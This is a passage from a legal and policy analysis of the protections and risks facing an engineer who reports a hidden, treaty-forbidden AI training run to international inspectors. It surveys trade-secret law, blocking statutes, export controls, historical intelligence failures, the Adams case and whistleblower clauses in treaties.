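The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a global treaty, protects the right to impart information "regardless of frontiers". In *International Human Rights Protections for Whistleblowers*, Curran describes a 2017 letter in which the UN's expert on free expression told Israel that whistleblowers must be protected from prosecution under secrecy laws. But the expert can only write to governments, and China has never ratified the covenant.

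### The Tshwane Principles

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, specifically address security secrets. Civil society groups and academic centres wrote them, and they bind no government. They would protect public personnel, including contractors in the security sector, who have reasonable grounds to believe that information shows certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, corruption, dangers to public safety and deliberate concealment of any of these. Breach of an arms control or AI treaty is not listed, so the engineer would probably have to rely on the public safety category.

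Unlike the Strasbourg test, the Principles treat motive as irrelevant unless the person knew the information was untrue. That suits a treaty body, which needs to know whether the forbidden run exists and has little reason to care why the engineer reported it. Anyone who goes public should disclose no more than is reasonably necessary. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Fact Sheet*, governments should consider prosecution only if the disclosure creates a genuine risk of serious harm and that risk outweighs the public's interest in knowing.

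### Agreeing in advance what insiders may disclose

Courts apply these tests after the person has already taken the risk of disclosing. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties to an AI agreement settle the limits beforehand. An insider could describe a possible violation in general terms and provide leads for inspectors to follow. She could not hand over models, data or code, except through technology that lets inspectors check a file without seeing its contents.

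The parties could also agree on what inspectors may ask. A government could then learn from its own employees if an inspector was pressing them for trade secrets. In one version of the scheme, an employee reads her company's declarations about her work on a computer that both sides guard. Neither side can see her screen. She then tells the inspectors whether the declarations are accurate.

Under such limits, the engineer would report the cluster, the dates and the missing log entries, and leave the code where it is. She would have a rule she can follow, and a charge of spying would be less plausible because she would be giving inspectors only what her government had agreed they could have. But agreed limits protect her only if national secrecy law incorporates them. They also make her report harder to prove, since the strongest evidence of a forbidden run may be the model itself.

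### Curveball and the Niger papers

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, governments relied on two pieces of weak evidence, one from a person and one from a document, that were both fabricated.

"Curveball" was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. This claim became a critical part of the American case for war (National Security Archive, 2007). The Germans passed on his reports but did not let the CIA interview him. American agencies still relied mainly on him when they concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had mobile production units.

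Some CIA officers doubted Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports testimony to a later inquiry that the agency's deputy director was warned that Curveball might be a fabricator. According to the testimony, the agency's director was also warned, at about midnight before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Both men said they did not remember the warnings. Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors searched the plant Curveball had described and found no sign of the laboratories. The invasion began the following month. The official American inquiry, the Silberman-Robb Commission (2005), reported that post-war inspectors also found no mobile weapons plants. The CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May, more than four years after the first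 of them.

The CIA found no evidence that an exile group or any other organization had directed him, according to the commission's findings quoted in The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*. Asking whether a foreign service was behind his report would therefore not have exposed him.

The Niger papers appeared to record a sale of about 500 tonnes of uranium to Iraq. Italian intelligence had been telling the CIA about such a deal since late 2001, and an Italian journalist gave the papers to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. A State Department analyst quickly suspected forgery, but the United States did not give copies to the IAEA until February 2003. The agency's staff compared the papers with public records and found obvious mistakes, including a letter dated 2000 that carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March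 the agency's head told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic. By then President Bush had cited British intelligence on Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in his State of the Union address. Britain maintained that its claim rested on other evidence.

The IAEA exposed the forgery in about a month, but the United States had held the papers for nearly four months. In both cases, the people best able to check the evidence got access to it late.

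### Checking a report

A treaty body would first ask whether the person could have known what she reports. Baker and colleagues suggest confirming employees' identities from publications and social media, and testing whether they have the knowledge their job requires. Anonymity protects the reporter, but it makes these checks much harder and so weakens her report as evidence.

The equivalent questions for documents are who made the file, who has held it since, and how it reached the treaty body. The Niger papers came through a middleman who wanted to sell them, which should have been a warning.

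Corroboration counts only if it is independent. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the Silberman-Robb Commission wrote that analysts had replicated the laboratories described by the source Curveball, but the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg concluded that apparently only drawings existed. A drawing based on a source's story cannot confirm the story. A treaty body could similarly mistake one account for two if the engineer also told a national intelligence agency, which then forwarded her account as its own finding.

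Inspection should come before any public accusation. Under the online MIRI text, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. The text allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year, and false reports would use up that allowance.

An invented example shows how much the number of false reports matters. Suppose a country has 1,000 computing clusters, ten of which are secretly used for forbidden runs, and insiders report five of them. The treaty body can also check power readings, which look suspicious at 80% of violating clusters and 10% of compliant ones.

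| Compliant clusters that attract a false report | True reports | False reports | Chance that a given report is true | Chance if the power reading is also suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 34% | 80% |
| 10% | 5 | 99 | 5% | 29% |

The engineer's report is identical in every row, but it is strong evidence in the first and weak evidence in the last. Even in the last row, it raises the chance of a violation at her cluster from 1% to about 5%, which justifies a simple check but not an accusation. That row also has 104 reports, far more than the 20 inspections allowed. Inspecting only the clusters with suspicious power readings would reduce the inspections needed to about 14, but would miss one of the five true reports.

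AI-generated documents could push a treaty body towards the last row. A language model can produce hundreds of consistent internal memos and would probably not put the wrong minister's name on a letter. A cheating government could flood the reporting channel with fakes to bury a true report, or dismiss a genuine document as AI-generated. Documents would therefore prove less on their own, and leads that inspectors can test would matter more. This is another argument for Baker and colleagues' limits, since the location of a cluster is easier to verify than a leaked file. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors take a cryptographic fingerprint of declared records, which would reveal any later change. Inspectors could also check a leaked copy against the fingerprint.

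### Penalties for false reports

Some penalty for deliberate lies is reasonable, especially if the treaty pays rewards. Baker and colleagues would reduce the temptation to lie by paying only when someone independently confirms the allegation. But a penalty that also covers honest mistakes would make the evidence worse. If it scared off half of the honest insiders in the middle row of the table and none of the liars, the chance that a given report was true would fall from 34% to about 20%.

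The Strasbourg court looks at what the person did to check the information. In *Halet* it said that a whistleblower who has diligently tried to verify information does not lose protection merely because it later proves wrong. Someone who passes on a rumour with no evidence does not act in good faith. The engineer sees only part of the company's work, so the run she found might have an exemption she had never heard of. Even then, she should keep her protection if she compared the logs with the cluster's activity before reporting.

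The treaty body or an independent court should decide whether a report was a lie, and only after an inspection. Romania insisted that Bucur's claims were false while withholding the files that could have settled the question, and a government hiding a forbidden run could do the same to the engineer.

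## Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Even if no prosecutor treats the engineer as a spy, her employer can still sue her for disclosing its trade secrets or breaking her contract. In some countries, disclosing a trade secret is also a crime.

### What counts as a trade secret

In U.S. federal law, the term "trade secret" covers business, scientific and technical information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it (18 U.S.C. § 1839). The European Union's definition is very similar.

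Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, clearly qualify as trade secrets, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. Training methods qualify because they would save a competitor months of research. Compute figures, such as the number of chips and the length of a training run, are less obvious, but they will usually qualify if the company keeps them secret, because a rival could use them to estimate what a given level of ability costs.

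The engineer can disclose a trade secret without taking a document. Facts that an employee has memorised can qualify as trade secrets, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

It is less clear whether the violation itself can be a trade secret. Hiding the forbidden training run benefits the company mainly by helping it avoid enforcement, and a competitor could do little with the information. The preamble to the EU's directive on trade secrets refers to a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, which a company would struggle to show for a breach of the law. The American definition has no such wording, so a company could argue that its rivals would gain from learning that it was training a larger model.

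### The American immunity, phrase by phrase

Congress created an immunity for whistleblowers in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It is now section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code, and its reach depends on a few phrases:

- "Any Federal or State trade secret law." The immunity covers both lawsuits and prosecutions under these laws. It does not mention breach of contract, the Espionage Act or the trade-secret laws of other countries.
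- "In confidence." This excludes a disclosure to a newspaper.
- "Federal, State, or local government official, either directly or indirectly." The only other permitted recipient is a lawyer. The list has no foreign government or international organization on it.
- "Solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." The engineer could be wrong about the violation and still qualify. But "solely" would let her employer argue that she also wanted a reward. The text does not specify whose law, and a court might decide that breaching a non-self-executing treaty violates none.

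The engineer could argue that a report to a treaty body reaches a federal official "indirectly," since the MIRI draft's technical body would pass it on to Washington. The argument is weak, because she would also have given the secret to the treaty body and, through it, to China.

Until 2016, the exemption also covered only disclosures to American authorities, and only to those with power over the violation in question. Congress then removed the second condition and extended the exemption to disclosures made to lawyers or in court filings under seal. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, says that AI staff can now disclose trade secrets only if the information concerns a violation of law, and only in confidence to the government, perhaps through a lawyer.

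The words "State, or local" are probably the most useful to an engineer whose federal government is part of the deception, because they let her take the secret to a state attorney general without liability under trade-secret law. She would still risk prosecution under the Espionage Act if the run had a defence purpose.

### Economic espionage

American law has two trade-secret crimes. The ordinary one, section 1832, carries up to ten years in prison. The offender must intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and must intend or know that this will injure the owner. An honest report to inspectors does not fit that description well.

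Section 1831, *Economic espionage*, fits much better and carries a maximum of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The prosecution must prove that the defendant took, copied or passed on a trade secret without authorization, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, "foreign instrumentality" or foreign agent. Unlike section 1832, section 1831 does not require the defendant to be aware of injury to the owner, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* explains. The benefit need not be economic, since the case law quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage* refers to "any manner of benefit".

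It is unclear whether a treaty body is a foreign instrumentality, which the statute defines as an entity that is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". An organization with dozens of members, including the United States, is not obviously controlled by any one government. A prosecutor could reply that American courts normally read singular terms in a statute as including the plural, and that member states jointly sponsor the body by funding it. This argument would be stronger if one foreign state supplied most of the budget or staff.

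The engineer could win on this point and still be convicted. As under the Espionage Act, she would know that proof of an American violation would benefit the other member states. An inspector on loan from a national ministry might also count as a foreign agent, since the definition includes any "delegate, or representative" of a foreign government.

Her better defence is that section 1831 is aimed at spying. The Ninth Circuit tells judges to use its instruction when there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. A treaty inspection that the United States agreed to is hard to describe that way. But this limit comes from case law, not the statute.

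A defendant can be guilty of attempt even if the information was not a trade secret, provided they reasonably believed that it was. Under section 1837, the law also covers conduct abroad by American citizens and permanent residents, and by anyone else if part of the offence took place in the United States. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, held that civil claims also cover conduct abroad if an act that furthered it took place in the United States, according to Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act*.

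### The European exception

Under article 5(b) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim if the defendant acted to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and did so to protect the general public interest. The directive does not limit who may receive the information, so recipients can include a treaty body, a foreign ministry or a newspaper.

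Abazi (2016) recounts that the European Commission gave whistleblowers little attention in its first draft, and that the exception for them took its final form after pressure from the European Parliament. BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016), a statement by two German employers' and industry federations, called the protection "unduly strong".

The exception blocks only the civil remedies that the directive creates, such as injunctions and damages. It does not affect contract law or any criminal offences in national law. The preamble refers to "directly relevant" wrongdoing, so a whistleblower who disclosed much more than the violation could fall outside the exception.

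The EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), gives much stronger protection to a smaller group. It requires member states to protect people who report breaches of listed EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to Koivula and Koch. If a whistleblower meets the directive's conditions, article 21(7) makes disclosing a trade secret lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive and rules out liability "of any kind", including for breach of secrecy. The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

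Under these conditions, the report must again go to the employer, a national authority that the member state has designated, or an EU body, so reporting to a treaty body does not qualify. The directive also protects public disclosure in some situations, including when an authority may be colluding with the offender, as in the engineer's case. So if the hidden run also breached a listed EU law, she might have more protection for telling a newspaper than for confidentially telling the treaty's inspectors. This is probably an oversight, since the directive deals with EU law and its drafters had no reason to consider treaty inspectors. Neither route overrides national rules on classified information.

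### What Chinese law offers

China's market regulator issued new trade-secret rules in February 2026, effective that June. The rules list algorithms, data and code as possible trade secrets, and data from failed experiments can also qualify, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026). Article 15 contains an exception for whistleblowers, which Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026) describes as the first in Chinese regulations.

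Under that exception, disclosing a trade secret "in accordance with the law" to state organs or statutory administrative bodies is generally not an infringement if the purpose is to expose illegal acts or protect national security or the public interest. The rules do not explicitly limit these bodies to Chinese ones, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to include foreign ones. If the information is also a state secret, the much harsher state-secrets law applies instead.

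China has also had an economic espionage offence since 2021. Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally provides trade secrets to an institution, organization or person outside the country with up to five years in prison, or longer in serious cases. Unlike the American offence, it does not require a foreign government to benefit, so a prosecutor would not need to decide whether a treaty body counts as one.

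| Exception | Permitted recipients | Would it cover a confidential report to a treaty body? |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 1833(b) | American officials at any level; lawyers | Almost certainly not |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive, article 5(b) | Anyone | Yes, but only against civil trade-secret claims |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, article 21(7) | Employer, designated national authorities, EU bodies, sometimes the public | No |
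| China, article 15 of the 2026 rules | State organs and statutory administrative bodies | Probably not |

### What AI companies put in their contracts

A confidentiality agreement can cover far more than trade secrets, because the company decides what to call confidential. Contracts in the AI industry have also used non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, and arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private tribunal instead of a court. The strongest pressure comes from equity, because much of an employee's pay may be in company shares and some contracts have let the company take them back.

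In the best-known case, OpenAI required departing employees until 2024 to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned, according to LawAI. The terms would have barred them for life from criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised to drop the provisions.

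That July it emerged that insiders had also complained about agreements that seemed to require staff to get the company's permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports, and in October 2024 it published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticizes the policy for giving few specific guarantees and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company. In late 2025 Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy.

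These changes are mostly voluntary. LawAI points out that, by default, American companies can still use broad confidentiality agreements to prevent most kinds of whistleblowing. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements on public policy grounds, but an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will do so.

Some laws void or restrict confidentiality terms, usually for reports to particular recipients. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, protects reports to the SEC about securities violations. California's general whistleblower statute forbids policies that stop employees from reporting violations of law to a government agency or within the company, and its newer AI statute extends this to some safety reports. Article 24 of the EU Whistleblower Directive goes furthest, because no contract can waive the rights the Directive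 gives, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. But those rights exist only for reports to the recipients the Directive covers. None of these rules clearly frees an employee to talk to a treaty body.

### Enforcing a contract in another country

Suppose the engineer works in France under a contract governed by Californian law. The EU's Rome I Regulation on contracts allows the parties to choose that law, but their choice cannot remove protections that are mandatory where she habitually works. A French court would therefore apply France's version of article 24 to a report that the Whistleblower Directive covers. For a report to a treaty body, she would have to rely on public policy or on freedom of expression, including the balancing test in *Halet*.

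Arbitration makes it easier for the company to pursue her abroad. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. A court may refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy, but judges tend to interpret this exception narrowly. No treaty makes American court judgments enforceable so widely.

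A company may not need a foreign court to silence a former employee abroad. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, wrote a critical book about the company, and Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting it. When she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she refused to speak whenever the conversation came near Facebook, Transformer reports. A company can withhold equity even more easily, because it keeps the record of who owns its shares. A whistleblower would have to sue to get her equity back, possibly in the country she had left.

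### A description or a copy of the logs

The engineer could limit her report to the treaty body to a description of the cluster, the dates and the missing log entries. If she said that the run exceeded the limit but left out the exact compute figure and the training method, the company would have trouble identifying a trade secret in her report. Even if the company found one, article 5(b) should defeat its claim in Europe. Her main risks would be her confidentiality agreement and, if the government had made the run a secret project, the official-secrets laws.

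A copy of the full logs is much riskier for the whistleblower. The logs can show how many chips the company used, which settings it chose and how quickly the model improved, all of which a competitor would value. Sending them to the treaty body would fall outside the American immunity and could support a charge of economic espionage. In Europe she would have to explain why inspectors needed the whole file when a few lines might have proved the violation.

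Copying the files can itself be unlawful. The Trade Secrets Directive treats unauthorized copying as unlawful acquisition, although article 5(b) can excuse it. China's new rules also treat unauthorized downloads to a personal device as unlawful acquisition, and their exception mentions only disclosure. The American immunity likewise covers disclosure but not unlawful access. The engineer was allowed to read the logs while she traced the fault, but perhaps not to take them home.

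An employee who gives documents to a lawyer may still be unable to get a lawsuit over them dismissed early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a claim against such an employee because it could not yet tell whether he had taken the documents only to report a violation.

The description would often be enough, since inspectors could then demand the logs under the treaty. The best reason to copy the logs is the risk that the company will delete them first. An American engineer who feared that could copy only the relevant entries, leave them with her lawyer, and send the treaty body the description.

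## Laws against sending evidence abroad

Sending evidence out of the country can be a crime even if it contains no state secrets or trade secrets. Some states have blocking statutes, which forbid people to give evidence or data to foreign authorities without official permission. These laws are meant to make foreign investigators go through the home government. The transfer itself can be the offence, whereas prosecutors using a secrecy law have to show that the information was protected.

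The chairman of a Zurich asset management firm tried to settle with American prosecutors over clients who might have evaded US tax. The prosecutors declined to request the client files through official channels, so in November 2013 he flew to the United States and had a lawyer give them a USB stick with 109 files. A Swiss court fined him 10,000 francs. In *148 IV 66* (2021), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction because only Swiss authorities could lawfully pass the files from Switzerland to a foreign government, even if copies were also stored in a third country.

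### Switzerland

The chairman had broken article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, *Unlawful activities on behalf of a foreign state* (1937). It punishes anyone who does a public authority's work for a foreign state on Swiss territory without authorization. It also covers such acts for a "foreign party or organisation", so working for a treaty body could count. Federal departments grant authorization in their own fields.

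If the engineer worked in Switzerland, telling inspectors what she saw would probably not be an official act. Collecting company files for them would be much closer to what the chairman did. The Supreme Court said that people may hand over only files they are free to dispose of, which excludes non-public information that identifies third parties. Carrying the files abroad first would not protect her, because the offence need only take place partly in Switzerland.

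Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code, *Industrial espionage*, makes it a crime to make a trade secret available to a foreign official agency, organization or private company. Because the recipient is foreign, what would otherwise be a private dispute is treated as a crime against the state. The article has no permit procedure and applies to acts committed outside Switzerland, according to *Selling Swiss bank customers' confidential data*, by the law firm CMS.

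Swiss courts define "secret" broadly enough to include wrongdoing. According to the ruling summary in datenrecht.ch's *BGE 101 IV 312*, conduct that breaches a contract can be a protected secret. In an earlier case, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that article 273 did not cover people who report ordinary smuggling. The engineer therefore could not assume that a forbidden training run fell outside the definition of a secret.

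Swiss prosecutors use article 273. JAAC (1985), a collection of Swiss administrative decisions, records that they opened an investigation in August 1983 and seized files in Zug that were packed for shipment abroad. In 2013 a defendant was acquitted because his emails contained only vague information and his own guesses, according to datenrecht.ch. Vague reports are therefore safer to make but less useful to inspectors.

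### France

Article 1 of France's blocking statute, Law 68-678 of 1968, applies to French citizens, residents and the staff of organizations based in France. It forbids them to give foreign public authorities economic, industrial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Article 1 bis forbids anyone to disclose information meant as evidence in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, whether or not it could harm France.

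Both articles apply "subject to treaties", so an AI treaty that expressly authorized insiders to report would probably protect them from this charge. Without such a clause, it is unclear whether a treaty body that France has joined counts as a "foreign" authority.

A 2022 decree requires companies that receive a foreign request for information to contact SISSE, an economic security office in the French economy ministry (Jones Day, *France Adopts a New Decree*, 2022). SISSE then gives an opinion on whether the statute applies. This procedure is designed for companies answering requests and does not clearly cover an employee who volunteers information.

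Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022) says the French government decided against raising the penalties for breaking the statute, reportedly because tougher ones would not have impressed some foreign authorities. When the law firm Hausfeld wrote *Document production under the lens*, French courts had enforced the law only once, fining a lawyer €10,000 for seeking evidence for an American lawsuit. Individuals therefore face some risk, though a small one.

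Logs may also contain personal data, such as colleagues' names. Alerion Avocats' *French Blocking Statute, a revival* notes that Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts transfers of personal data to courts and authorities outside the EU unless an international agreement provides for them.

### China

China has three overlapping rules on sending evidence abroad. One of them, Article 36 of the Data Security Law, bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, secret or not.

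Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same rule for personal information, but it binds only "handlers", those who decide why and how to process the information. The handler is normally the company, though an employee who copies a file for her own purposes might become one.

Article 4 of the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law forbids anyone in China to give foreign countries, without consent, evidence or assistance covered by that law. The article applies only to criminal matters and sets no penalty of its own.

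A Chinese court could treat a treaty body as a foreign court or police force, though it is not literally either, if the body passed reports to foreign governments or could start a process leading to sanctions. Published penalties under these articles are rare, and companies mostly cite the articles in American lawsuits as a reason not to produce documents. Prosecutors have little need for them against an individual, since the state-secrets offences carry much longer sentences.

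| Law | Whom it binds | Does it cover a treaty body? | Who can give permission | Usual maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, article 271 | Anyone acting at least partly in Switzerland | Yes, if the act is an official one | The responsible federal department | 3 years; more in serious cases |
| Switzerland, article 273 | Anyone, anywhere | Yes | No procedure in the article | 3 years; more in serious cases |
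| France, Law 68-678 | Citizens, residents and staff; anyone under article 1 bis | Unclear | No permit; SISSE gives an opinion | 6 months and €18,000 |
| China, Data Security Law, article 36 | Organizations and individuals in China | Unclear | The competent Chinese authority | Fine of 500,000 yuan |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, article 41 | Handlers of personal information | Unclear | The competent Chinese authority | Fine of 1 million yuan |
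| China, Judicial Assistance Law, article 4 | Organizations and individuals in China | Unclear | The competent Chinese authority | None in the article |

The permission procedures are useless to the engineer. To apply, she would have to tell her government what she wanted to report, and her government is helping to hide the run.

### Export controls

The United States has no general blocking statute, but its export controls can have a similar effect. They require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to certain countries. Under the Export Administration Regulations, explaining controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, or letting one inspect it, is a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or refugee. If the engineer showed controlled source code to a Chinese inspector in San Francisco, the law would treat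 her as having exported it to China. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

The US Commerce Department created the first export control on AI model weights in January 2025. It covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Other export controls can still apply if the recipient is, for example, a blacklisted company or a foreign military intelligence agency.

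Most evidence of a forbidden run could probably be sent abroad without an American export licence. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, which does not include the fact that a cluster ran for six weeks. Logs containing design details of advanced chips might need a licence. If the run was a military project, the stricter rules on defence exports could also apply.

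On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

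Whether a Chinese engineer would need an export licence depends on what she hands over. China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and an unpaid report to inspectors is none of these. A description of a cluster's location and running time would also hardly count as technology. Handing over a copy of the model or its training code would be much harder to defend. If either were technology that China prohibits exporting, she could not get a licence even if she risked applying.

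### Stanley Adams and Hoffmann-La Roche

Stanley Adams was a Maltese manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel. On 25 February 1973 he wrote to the European Commission, which enforced competition law in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Switzerland was not a member. Adams described how Roche was breaking competition law in the vitamin market and asked the Commission not to connect his name with the matter. He later met officials in Brussels and sent them copies of internal documents. He left Roche in October 1973 and moved to Italy with his family in 1974.

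According to the European Court of Justice (1985) in *Adams v Commission*, Commission officials tried in October 1974 to obtain the same documents from Roche's subsidiaries in Paris and Brussels. When that failed, they gave the subsidiaries copies of Adams's documents, after removing marks they thought could identify the source.

On 8 November Roche's lawyer visited the Commission. He suggested that if it identified the source, Roche would cooperate with the investigation and not seek a prosecution under article 273. The officials thought the threat was a bluff. They turned the lawyer down in December but never tried to warn Adams. Roche had already concluded from the copies that Adams was the main suspect, and it filed a criminal complaint on 18 December.

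Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December 1974, as he crossed the border from Italy with his family. They held him in solitary confinement, did not let him contact his family, and questioned his wife, who killed herself on 10 January 1975. Adams was released that March on bail of 25,000 francs, which the Commission later reimbursed. It also paid his legal fees.

Adams's information was good. In June 1976 the Commission fined Roche for abusing its dominant position, and the Court of Justice later upheld most of that decision. Three weeks after the fine, a Basel court convicted Adams in absentia of economic espionage and betraying trade secrets and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. His appeals failed.

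Donnez (1980) argues in *Report on the Adams case*, written for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, that a 1972 trade agreement between Switzerland and the EEC should have helped Adams. The agreement declared abuse of a dominant position incompatible with its proper functioning. Treaties were automatically part of Swiss law and took precedence over earlier statutes, but the judges considered only the criminal code. The agreement did not mention informants, and its duty to share information applied to governments, which had to report to a joint committee. An AI treaty that also doesn't mention informants could fail to protect an insider in the same way, even in a country where judges apply treaties directly.

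Adams sued the Commission in 1983. The Court of Justice ruled in November 1985 that an institution that accepts information offered on condition of anonymity must respect that condition, and that this duty continued after Adams left Roche. The Commission was liable because it made no attempt to find and warn him after the lawyer's visit.

The court awarded Adams only half of his damages. It blamed him for not telling the Commission that the documents could identify him, for not asking how it would use them, and for returning to Switzerland without checking the risk. Fabri (2012), in *The Price of Whistle blowing*, calls the reduction outrageous and argues that an informant has no right to follow a confidential investigation. The objection is strong, because Adams had no way of knowing about the lawyer's threat.

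The judgment left the amount to negotiation, and the two sides had still not settled in June 1986, according to Hansard, the record of the British parliament (*HC Deb 09 June 1986 vol 99 c36W*, 1986). A summary quoted by Fabri puts the payment at £200,000, about 40% of the whistleblower's costs. An insider betrayed by an AI treaty body might get nothing, because international organizations usually have immunity in national courts, so the treaty would have to create a tribunal that could hear the claim.

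### Lawful ways to report

The most reliable solution is for the treaty to license reports in advance. Donnez suggested adding a note to the 1972 agreement saying that the two Swiss offences did not apply to acts meant to help enforce it. American export rules are a partial model because they exempt transfers to the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate for official inspections. An AI treaty would need to extend such an exemption to employees acting without their company's consent. Chinese authorities could publish a standing approval for reports to the treaty body.

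Describing the violation orally gives the engineer only limited protection. The French statute and the American export rules explicitly cover speech. Adams maintained that he had informed the Commission only orally, but the Basel court noted his oral reports in its judgment against him. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, by contrast, covers only recorded information, although speaking to foreign investigators might still count as assistance under the judicial assistance law. The main benefit of speaking is that the engineer can leave out technical details, much as Baker and colleagues' proposed limits on disclosure would require.

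The engineer could also leave the evidence where it is and tell inspectors where to look. They would read the logs on site under their treaty powers, so no file would cross a border. The host state would have to authorize this, since article 271 restricts official acts for foreign bodies on Swiss soil and American law can treat a foreign inspector's reading of the logs as an export. The draft export controls do not cover testing through a programming interface, so inspectors could test a Chinese model that way. But the engineer's tip would still need protection, because in Switzerland even the location of the logs could be a trade secret.

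## Treaty clauses that forbid punishing people who report

The trade agreement that should have helped Stanley Adams did not mention informants. Several later treaties protect people who report violations, or at least those who use the treaty's own procedures, and an AI agreement could copy their wording. The record so far suggests that such clauses do little for people whose governments are determined to punish them, but are somewhat more useful to other governments that want to object.

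### What a clause consists of

The wording of these clauses varies considerably across six treaties. The Aarhus Convention (1998) gives the public the right to get environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. The Escazú Agreement (2018) gives similar rights in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (2002) lets international inspectors visit prisons. The Maritime Labour Convention (2006) sets working conditions on ships. The UN Convention against Corruption (2003) and the Council of Europe's Civil Law Convention on Corruption (1999) deal with bribery and related wrongdoing.

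| Clause | Whom it protects | Recipients | Harms it bans | Duty | Who hears a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus, article 3(8) | Anyone exercising rights under the Convention | Authorities, courts, the treaty's Compliance Committee | Penalizing, persecuting or harassing "in any way" | Shall | Compliance Committee; Special Rapporteur |
| Torture Protocol, articles 15 and 21 | Any person or organization | The UN inspectors; the national inspection body | Any sanction or other disadvantage | Shall | No individual procedure; inspectors can raise it with the state |
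| UN corruption convention, article 32 | Witnesses, experts and victims who testify, and people close to them | Courts and investigators | Retaliation and intimidation | Shall, within the state's means | No individual procedure; states review each other |
| UN corruption convention, article 33 | Anyone reporting in good faith and on reasonable grounds | "Competent authorities" | "Unjustified treatment" | Shall consider | As for article 32 |
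| Maritime Labour Convention, regulations 5.1.5 and 5.2.2 | Seafarers | The ship's master, the flag state, officials in foreign ports | Any adverse action over a complaint | Shall prohibit and penalize | Flag state and port officials |
| Civil Law Convention, article 9 | Employees with reasonable grounds who report in good faith | "Responsible persons or authorities" | "Unjustified sanction" | Shall | National courts; a Council of Europe group reviews states |
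| Escazú, article 9 | Defenders of human rights in environmental matters | None named | Attacks, threats and intimidation | Shall | The treaty's compliance committee |

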